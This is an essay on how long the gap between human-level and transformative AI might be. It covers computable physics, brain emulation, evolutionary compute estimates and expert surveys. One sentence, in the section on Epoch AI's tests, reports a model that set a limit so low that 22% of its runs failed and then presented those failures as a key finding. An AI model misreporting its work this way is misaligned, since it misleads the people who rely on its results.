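# How Long Would Preparation for Transformative AI Take, Given Computable Physics and Human-Level Intelligence?

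## What is being estimated?

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as a person. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The interval between the arrival of human-level AI and the arrival of transformative AI could be a few months or several decades, and AI researchers disagree about which. Its length matters mostly because governments, companies and everyone else would have to do much of their preparation during it.

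The question assumes that human-level intelligence exists and that physics is computable, meaning that a computer with enough time and memory could calculate what any physical system will do, to any desired precision. Even if both assumptions hold, an unknown amount of work remains before transformative AI.

### Abilities and effects

Human-level AI is often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both terms are defined by what a system can do, so in principle one could decide whether a system qualifies by examining it alone. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so one would have to observe the world as well.

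Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, credit the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 set the bar at a change as large as the agricultural or the Industrial Revolution. Later forecasters have often put a number on it, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND, is itself a small sign of the times: language models drafted most of the prose, and the human authors checked it.)

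Sarma and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to its effects on society into three stages. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Companies then build it into products and workflows that many people use. It measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security only after that. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

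AI might also become transformative without reaching human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, and today's most expensive AI work would become an ordinary commodity even if the best models never improved again. If this alone proved as disruptive as steam power, the interval from human-level to transformative AI would be negative, because transformative AI would have come first. The definitions allow this, although the question makes most sense if human-level AI comes first.

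### Two readings of the question

"Human-level intelligence exists" can mean two things. On the main reading, somebody has built human-level AI, and the interval runs from that day until the world has changed.

On the other reading, the given intelligence is that of humans, and the first human-level AI is still to come. Human minds are too old to be a useful starting point, so in practice the quantity to estimate is the time left from today. The relevant evidence concerns how hard it is for people to build a machine that can do what a brain does, whereas the main reading concerns what a world that already has such machines would still have to do.

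Knowing the answer to one reading of the question helps little in answering the other. Someone can believe that human-level AI is fifty years away and that transformation would follow within months, or that human-level AI is almost here and that factories, hospitals and ministries would need thirty years to absorb it.

Published estimates often use other start and end points. In a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" meant that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might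 be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% the world might already be transforming.

Davidson's best guess for that stretch was a median of three years. For the further stretch from AGI to superintelligence, which is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant by "takeoff" in his book *Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed less than a year. Neither number is an estimate of the interval, because the three years end at roughly the point where the interval begins, and the final year ends when AI reaches a level of ability rather than when it has a given effect on the world. Davidson did consider using an effect as his measure, the time it takes for world economic growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year. That is easy to measure, but he saw that AI might improve explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere kept growth low.

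### Two kinds of preparation

Required preparation is the work the transformation cannot happen without. It may include more AI research, new chip factories and power stations, robots, laboratory experiments whose speed is limited by biology, and the slow reorganization of firms around AI. Protective preparation is the work of getting society ready, such as testing systems for safety, writing laws, securing computer networks, and helping people whose jobs disappear.

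Work to protect society can proceed alongside the work the technology requires, so the longer the required work takes, the more time society has to prepare. Legislators would have twenty years if the required work took twenty years from the arrival of human-level AI, but only one if AI systems finished it in a year, even if a good law takes five. Protective work delays the transformation only if someone with the power to do so makes it a condition of going ahead. The worrying case is therefore one in which the technology needs much less preparation than society does.

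Some protective work also has to be done before the transformation itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI system could be dangerous in cyberattack or biological research before many people use it, and before it counts as AGI under any definition. Security measures therefore have to keep pace with AI's abilities, while labour and education policy can follow the economic effects, which leaves more time to watch and adjust. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

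Protective preparation can begin before human-level AI arrives. The interval measures how much time is left after it arrives, so it is not a good reason to delay preparation.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast estimates whether or when something will happen, assuming that something else is true. The interval calls for a conditional forecast of how much later transformative AI would arrive if human-level AI arrived. A forecaster can have a fairly firm view on that without having any idea what year human-level AI will arrive.

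The condition can change the answer. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson simulated many possible futures under varied assumptions and gave takeoff times only for those in which full automation becomes possible by 2100. The futures he left out are disproportionately ones in which AGI is very hard to build, and in his model those futures also tend to have slow takeoffs. Leaving them out therefore probably makes the typical takeoff look somewhat faster.

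A more common mistake is to subtract the median date for human-level AI from the median date for transformative AI and call the result the median interval. The median of a forecast is the point that the true answer is as likely to fall before as after, and the difference between two medians may not be the median of the difference.

| World | Human-level AI | Transformative AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
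| A | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
| B | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| C | 2060 | 2061 | 1 year |

The median date for human-level AI is 2035 and the median date for transformative AI is 2050. The gaps in the three worlds are 20 years, 1 year and 1 year, so the median gap is 1 year. Subtracting the median dates instead gives 15 years, which is not the gap in any world, because 2035 comes from world B and 2050 from world A.

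The error can also go the other way. If the dates for human-level AI are 2030, 2040 and 2045, and the corresponding dates for transformative AI are 2040, 2041 and 2055, the medians are one year apart but the median gap is ten years.

Averages do not have this problem. In the table, the average dates are about seven years and four months apart, which is also the average of the three gaps. But an average date is undefined if there is some chance that the event never happens, which is one good reason to prefer medians here.

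A forecaster needs a view on which finishing dates go with which starting dates. One way is to ask people directly about the gap. Another is to simulate whole histories and measure the gap in each, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does when it reports the time between milestones separately from the dates. A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, but the 69 years between those dates are not a median estimate of the wait.

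### A blurred starting line

All of this assumes that people would know human-level AI when they saw it. In November 2026 that looked doubtful.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

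In the same month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six models performed on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two strongest models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

In an earlier round of the same exercise, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each piece of work against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The two leading models met 65% of them on average, which still counts as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The missing 35% may well be the hard part. In a pilot experiment, one model set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models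 under study. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. One model had become good enough at one task, making basic charts, that Epoch AI dropped it from the test and partly automated it.

Other measurements show the same unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, on real freelance projects, the best agent tested did work as good as the human professional's only 15.8% of the time, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared.

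Has human-level AI arrived? The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI was here at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) answered "almost", using a limited definition: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer.

The estimate depends heavily on which humans the machine has to match. Genewein and colleagues compare it with the median person, while the AI Futures Project uses top experts.

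| Source | Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | Match the median person on most cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | Superintelligence | Outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Automate AI research fully, with no further need for human researchers |
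| AI Futures Project | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Epoch AI's results support different conclusions under these two standards. A model that cannot do a specialist employee's work clearly does not match top experts at virtually everything. But most adults, picked at random, would presumably fail Epoch AI's tasks too, so the result does not rule out AGI in the DeepMind sense. "Nearly all cognitive work" includes a great deal of specialist work. The fair comparison for that work is with the people who do it for a living, and the six models fell short of that standard.

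Because AI abilities are uneven, any definition of human-level AI starts the interval late for some purposes. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because today's models are. Lagging abilities delay the date on which a system qualifies as human-level, while its more advanced abilities are already changing the world. A strict definition therefore shortens the interval between human-level and transformative AI without making transformative AI arrive sooner. The end of the interval may be no more clearly defined, since they think a series of transformative changes is more likely than a single step.

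Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind use "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do it in a tenth of the time or less. The AI Futures Project compares AI with individuals, so the two bars are hard to compare exactly, but DeepMind's looks higher. DeepMind's bar for AGI is certainly lower than top-expert performance, and Genewein and colleagues even allow that a system at the level of human experts across the board would arguably be a form of superintelligence already. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what each machine will be able to do and when it will arrive, yet report quite different waits between "human-level" and "superintelligent" AI.

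## What do computable physics and human minds tell us about building AI?

The premise about physics is that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy with finite resources. Brains are physical systems that think, so if the premise is true, some program would make a large enough computer behave as intelligently as a person. Human-level AI would then be possible, but the premise does not imply anything about how long people would need to find such a program or whether they could afford to run it.

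### What "computable" means

In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The current state and the symbol under the scanner determine what the machine writes, which way the tape moves, and which state comes next. Turing showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. Modern computers are universal machines with limited memory.

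The claim that nature never does anything a Turing machine could not imitate is substantial, because there are things Turing machines cannot do. No Turing machine can work out, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will eventually stop. Most real numbers also have no program that prints their digits, because all possible programs can be listed in order, one for each whole number, and Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers.

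People sometimes defend that claim by citing the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently in the 1930s. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, a "computer" in 1936 was a person who calculated with pencil and paper, and the thesis is that a Turing machine can do any calculation such a person could do by following exact instructions without insight. Whether a Turing machine can also simulate a thunderstorm or a brain is a separate question. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) makes the same point about physical machines in general. Piccinini's *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007) argues that the best-known attempts to derive a computational theory of the mind from the thesis are unsound.

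*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) restates the Church-Turing thesis as the physical claim that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system that could exist with finite resources. Deutsch regarded this as an empirical principle, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, but it would be refuted if a theory that contradicted it passed its own tests. The principle is not logically necessary. An imaginary machine that took half as long over each step as over the one before would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, and could then settle whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Quantum computers do not violate the principle, because although they do some tasks faster, Deutsch showed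 that they compute no function that a Turing machine cannot.

Genewein and colleagues describe the premise as widely accepted but not undisputed, which seems fair.

### Emulating a brain

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument from brains to AI in four steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
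4. So there will be AI before long, unless a defeater gets in the way.

Chalmers used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a less demanding standard than matching specialists at their own work. A machine is any complex system whose parts follow laws. Emulating a brain means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

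By "before long", Chalmers meant within centuries. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Those estimates look cautious sixteen years later.

Computable physics supports the claim that people could emulate a brain, since a computer that can simulate physics can simulate a brain, particle by particle if necessary. It doesn't show that they could do so "before long". Chalmers based that part of the claim on the general record of science, noting that people have steadily become better at understanding and simulating biological machines and that this progress has no obvious limit. That is reasonable evidence, but much weaker than the evidence that the brain obeys physical laws.

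### Objections to emulation

**Non-computable physics.** The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism but holds that it uses quantum processes that follow no algorithm. He thinks explaining consciousness may take new physics, perhaps connected with the collapse of the wave function. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had earlier argued from Gödel's theorem that people are not machines. The theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and Lucas thought a person could still see that the statement was true. But to see this, a person must know that the axioms are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules describe their own brain.

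Chalmers replies that if brains are mechanisms that exploit unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build artificial mechanisms that exploit the same processes. Human-level AI would therefore still be possible even if Penrose is right about physics and the premise that physics is computable is false. It would not run on ordinary chips, though, and would presumably take much longer to build.

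Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis leaves less for non-computable physics to explain, because mathematical insight was supposed to be where computers fell short. The result is awkward for Penrose and Lucas, but it does not refute them, since they never denied that a machine could prove hard theorems.

In classical physics a particle's position can take any value in a continuous range, while a Turing machine works with finite strings of symbols. Deutsch concluded that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate any classical system. It can only approximate one in small steps.

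An approximate simulation of a brain is enough for present purposes. Brains are warm and noisy, so thinking can hardly depend on the fortieth decimal place of a voltage. Small errors may well grow until the simulated brain has different thoughts from the original, but a weather model also drifts away from the real weather and still produces realistic weather. The drift would matter only for predicting a particular person's thoughts.

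**Missing biological detail.** Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that human-level AI is impossible even though everything that happens in the brain is physical. They claim that nobody can get the equations for the brain's behaviour, or measure the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. They do not claim that the behaviour would be uncomputable given the right equations.

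This is a convincing objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle. But an emulation needs that much detail only if thinking depends on it, and a description of neurons and their connections might be enough. Nobody yet knows how coarse the description can be. More importantly, one can build an AI without copying any brain, as every AI company does.

Landgrebe and Smith argue against that route too, citing processes they call non-ergodic, in which the past is a poor guide to the future. In one of their examples, a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 0.9, a fall of about 5% a round, so almost every gambler goes broke. Data about the whole group would badly mislead any one gambler. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life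 is far less regular than this game, so a system trained on past data is not guaranteed to cope with what comes next.

Learning from the past comes with no guarantee, for computers or for people. People still do it in the same irregular world, using brains that are physical systems. If physics is computable, a computer could do whatever people do to cope.

Landgrebe and Smith also distrust high test scores, since the answers may have been in a model's training data. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a popular programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them and evidence that models had memorised some solutions. Some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers, which would have made the models look worse than they were. Memorisation cannot explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Landgrebe and Smith's doubts are more convincing for open-ended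 work that calls for judgement, where Epoch AI's graders also found that the best models fell short.

Landgrebe and Smith regard intelligence as the product of a whole organism living in a natural and social environment, not of a brain alone. But bodies and their surroundings are physical too, so a builder could simulate them or give the system a robot body. Their objection therefore affects how long building AI would take, not whether it is possible. A robot can gather experience of the physical world only in real time, so an AI that needed a childhood might take years to have one, although copies could then share what it had learned.

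Some philosophers, including John Searle and Ned Block, argue that a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. That is the right choice here, because a vaccine designed by a machine can work whether or not the machine has a mind.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument does not require anyone to understand the brain:

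1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless a defeater gets in the way.

Engineers have some intelligence and foresight, which natural selection lacks, so they ought to produce human-level intelligence faster than it did. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared building AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

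The doubtful step is inferring that engineers can create intelligence because evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments for it. The first is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so intelligence cannot be very hard to produce, and engineers will produce it too. This depends on optimism about engineers, and the history of life is not evidence for that optimism. The second is that engineers could repeat evolution by breeding programs on fast computers and keeping the most intelligent. Whether that is feasible depends on how much computing it takes.

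### Computable does not mean affordable

A process can be computable and still require too much computation to be practical. A brain has far more than 300 particles, yet an exact description of just 300, each with two possible quantum states, generally takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers. That is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Computer scientists have a stronger thesis about how many steps a computation takes. *Computing over the Reals* gives a version in which, if a physical system computes something in a certain number of steps, a Turing machine can do it in that number raised to some fixed power. Quantum computing has cast doubt on this. Even if it is true, the Turing machine could need far more steps than the physical system. If the power were three, a process of 10¹⁵ steps could take 10⁴⁵.

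The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation must include. Shulman and Bostrom list the floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The right-hand column shows that figure multiplied by 10¹¹, slightly more than the number of neurons in a human brain.

| Level of detail | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS per brain |
|---|---|---|
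| Models that treat many neurons as a unit | 1 to 10 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Realistic electrical model of each neuron | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

The most detailed model takes about a billion times as much computation as the coarsest, so the amount needed depends heavily on which model is good enough.

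Matching the brain's abilities without copying how it works would take less computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and compared four methods of estimating the computation needed. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

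When Shulman and Bostrom were writing, the fastest supercomputer was Japan's K computer, which ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. If Carlsmith is right, a computer with enough raw speed to match a brain already existed by 2012, but human-level AI did not follow. People lacked the right program, and finding one can take far more computing than running it. Chalmers had also judged software to be the main bottleneck.

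Repeating evolution is an extreme way of finding the program. Shulman and Bostrom started from 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and gave each of them the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. They then supposed that a computer had to simulate a billion years of these 10²⁵ neurons in a single year, which comes to 10³⁴ neurons' worth of work at any moment. With the costs per neuron in the table, the total is about 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. (Their paper gives 10³¹ as the lower end, but the figures they list do not go that low.)

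They assumed that ordinary computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, the job would become feasible 120 to 190 years after the K computer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, or computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold every year. That would shorten the wait to between 18 and 28 years. But the faster rate depends on rapidly rising investment and on better algorithms for today's kind of AI, and neither would necessarily help with breeding simulated insects.

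An engineer could avoid much of this work by selecting for intelligence alone and testing it in a simple artificial world. Much of evolution's work went into immune systems and parasites rather than intelligence, and mutations that have always killed their carriers keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer might reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, but found no good way to choose between these estimates.

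At the other extreme, a sceptic might insist that the artificial world must resemble the real one down to its particles, which would take an absurd amount of computing power. Giving the creatures robot bodies would avoid simulating a world, but evolution would then run in real time and might take millions of years.

These estimates are for repeating evolution, a very wasteful method that nobody has to use. The companies now closest to human-level AI train their models largely on human writing, which evolution did not have. Repeating evolution is the method we can be surest would work given enough time, but the figures show that it is infeasible. We can infer little from these figures about how long a better method would take.

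### What if evolution was lucky?

Even the full calculation assumes that Earth was a typical planet, which it may not have been. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would in a universe where intelligence evolves easily. This is an observation selection effect. People can only observe a history that led to people, so the fact that they evolved may tell them nothing about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

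Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, as Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by a hundred to one before you look at your room number. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

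The two rules give very different answers about how easily intelligence evolves. A universe where it evolves easily contains vastly more observers, so self-indication makes that universe vastly more probable. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the rule should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence points the other way by a trillion trillion to one. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt the rule. The rule also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that they exist.

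Self-sampling leads to a less dramatic conclusion. Everyone who evolved finds that they evolved, so that fact carries no information. We therefore have to look for evidence that the selection effect could not have produced.

Abilities that evolved more than once are evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants are clever too, and their lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, however unlikely that was. They need not find it in octopuses, so getting that far was probably not very hard once nervous systems existed. However, the worm already had a nervous system,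 and evolving one may have been the unlikely step. Octopus thinking may also be of a kind that no amount of further evolution would turn into mathematics.

The timing of human evolution provides more evidence. Suppose evolution had to complete several hard steps in order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that succeed, the chance that all the steps are complete by a given fraction of the available time is that fraction raised to the power of the number of steps. Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, with 1.1 billion left, so humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷, or 21%. With twenty it is about 1%, and with a hundred it is negligible. Luck could therefore explain a handful of hard steps, but is unlikely to explain a long series.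 Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor.

The evolutionary argument is weaker if intelligence rarely evolves. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence could have taken any length of time to evolve, so it would be a strange coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of a star. Since we arrived late, Carter thought that most planets like Earth probably never produce intelligence.

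These findings are compatible if the hard steps came early, for example at the origin of life or of complex cells. AI designers can skip those steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but don't defeat it, which seems right. The argument also matters less than it did in 2012, because people can now look at what AI companies have found instead of having to infer from animals whether intelligence is easy to find.

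### An upper limit with no date

If physics is computable, AIXI gives some idea of the best possible intelligence. AIXI is a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It starts out knowing only that some program could simulate its world. It treats every such program as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. Each extra binary digit in the shortest description of a world halves that world's initial probability. AIXI updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule after each observation and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

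Hutter and Shane Legg, who both co-wrote Genewein's report, have a matching measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its average reward over all computable worlds and tasks, with the same extra weight for simple ones. No agent can score higher than AIXI, though another agent may do better in a particular world, as a chess program does at chess.

AIXI's guarantees do not require the world to be regular in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. Its hypotheses include worlds that keep changing, provided they are computable. In principle, then, an agent can learn in an irregular world, although it may need a great deal of data or computation to do so.

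No finite amount of computation would be enough to run AIXI. To weigh all its hypotheses properly, it would have to determine which programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever, and no Turing machine can do this for every program. Oddly, because AIXI is uncomputable, none of its own hypotheses can describe a world that contains it.

Programs can approximate AIXI and get closer with more computing power, but the straightforward ones need so much more for each improvement that they have little practical use. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to build a modern engine. AIXI provides an upper limit on intelligence, but it can't be used to predict how quickly real systems will approach that limit, or whether they will pass human level in 2027 or 2090.

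### Taking "never" out of a forecast

The premises do change some forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that human-level AI is possible and a 45% chance that it will arrive by a certain date. Since it can arrive only if it is possible, learning that it is possible should raise the forecaster's estimate for that date from 45% to 50% (0.45 divided by 0.90).

An increase of five percentage points can move the median by years. If the forecaster's original probability was rising by one point a year, it would have reached 50% five years after the date in question, but now it reaches 50% on the date itself. A more sceptical forecaster, who gave human-level AI only a 60% chance of being possible and the same 45% chance of arriving by the date, would have to raise the chance of arrival by then to 75%.

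The calculation removes only the doubts that the premises resolve. Suppose four points of the first forecaster's 10% came from worries about non-computable physics, and the other six from a suspicion that human-level AI would always cost too much to build. Computable physics removes only the four points, so the chance rises from 45% to 0.45 divided by 0.96, or about 47%. The risk that a war or a permanent ban prevents human-level AI also remains, because it doesn't depend on whether such AI is possible.

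All of these adjustments apply to the time until the first human-level AI. They do not change the interval that follows, because anyone estimating that interval already assumes that human-level AI exists, and therefore that it is possible.

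## What do surveys and base rates say?

Two series of surveys have asked AI researchers how soon something greater would follow if human-level AI existed. Researchers typically answer that this is unlikely within two years and probable within thirty. Base rates, which are estimates from how often something has happened before, can't answer that question because human-level AI has no track record. They apply only to the second reading, the time until the first human-level AI.

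### Asking about the wait

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a questionnaire that they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the phrase "human-level", which puts some researchers off, and wrote of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. (One expert objected that they could not say what a typical human is, but eventually agreed to answer.)

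Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point. Their median estimate of the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions was 10% within 2 years of that point and 75% within 30 years.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
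| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The 75% figure depends heavily on who replied. People from the two AGI conferences, who had chosen to attend a meeting about building general AI, gave 42% of the answers. The average of the four groups' medians is 64%. The most-cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years at 50%. Answers to the thirty-year question also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

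Sceptics may have been less likely to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. None suggested that the missing respondents expected AI unusually late, but three answers are weak evidence.

The research group AI Impacts later put similar questions to much larger samples. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey. Its 2,778 respondents, 15% of those invited, had all published at leading AI venues. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence. The median chance for within 30 years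 was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys.

These answers hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Perhaps ChatGPT, released between the two surveys, changed researchers' minds about when such AI would arrive but not about what would happen next. Or perhaps most of them had never thought much about that second question and picked round numbers each time. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would come, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

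Grace and colleagues also asked about a dramatic increase in the rate of global technological progress, which is closer to the end of the interval. The median probabilities were 20% within 2 years and 80% within 30 years, so researchers expected this acceleration sooner than they expected vastly superhuman AI.

The date at which the probability passes 50% depends on the curve assumed between those two points. If the probability rises evenly from year 2 to year 30, it passes 50% after 16 years. If each doubling of the elapsed time adds the same amount of probability, it passes 50% after about 8 years. The same two methods give 17 to 24 years for vastly superhuman AI. These figures are rough because the median answers for 2 and 30 years may come from different people. Still, 8 to 16 years is probably the closest thing to a survey estimate of the interval.

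The AI Impacts estimate needs correcting because it starts from a more demanding milestone than human-level AI as defined here. To meet it, machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as wiring a house. An estimate that starts at human-level AI should also include the time from there to cheap, capable robots, unless the dramatic speed-up comes first.

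The 2023 respondents also read a short argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct.

### Two dates for almost the same event

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two groups should give similar dates.

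| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. A world that had not automated a single job would still count if someone could build the machines. The 69 years are therefore not an estimate of how long society would need to put capable machines to work. Sarma and colleagues come close to reading them that way when they describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

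So the 69 years cannot measure the interval, even apart from the problem of subtracting medians. Neither date marks a transformation of the world, and different people gave the two dates. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the difference. They note that only the question about tasks began by assuming that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Looking for the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a late date for automating all of them.

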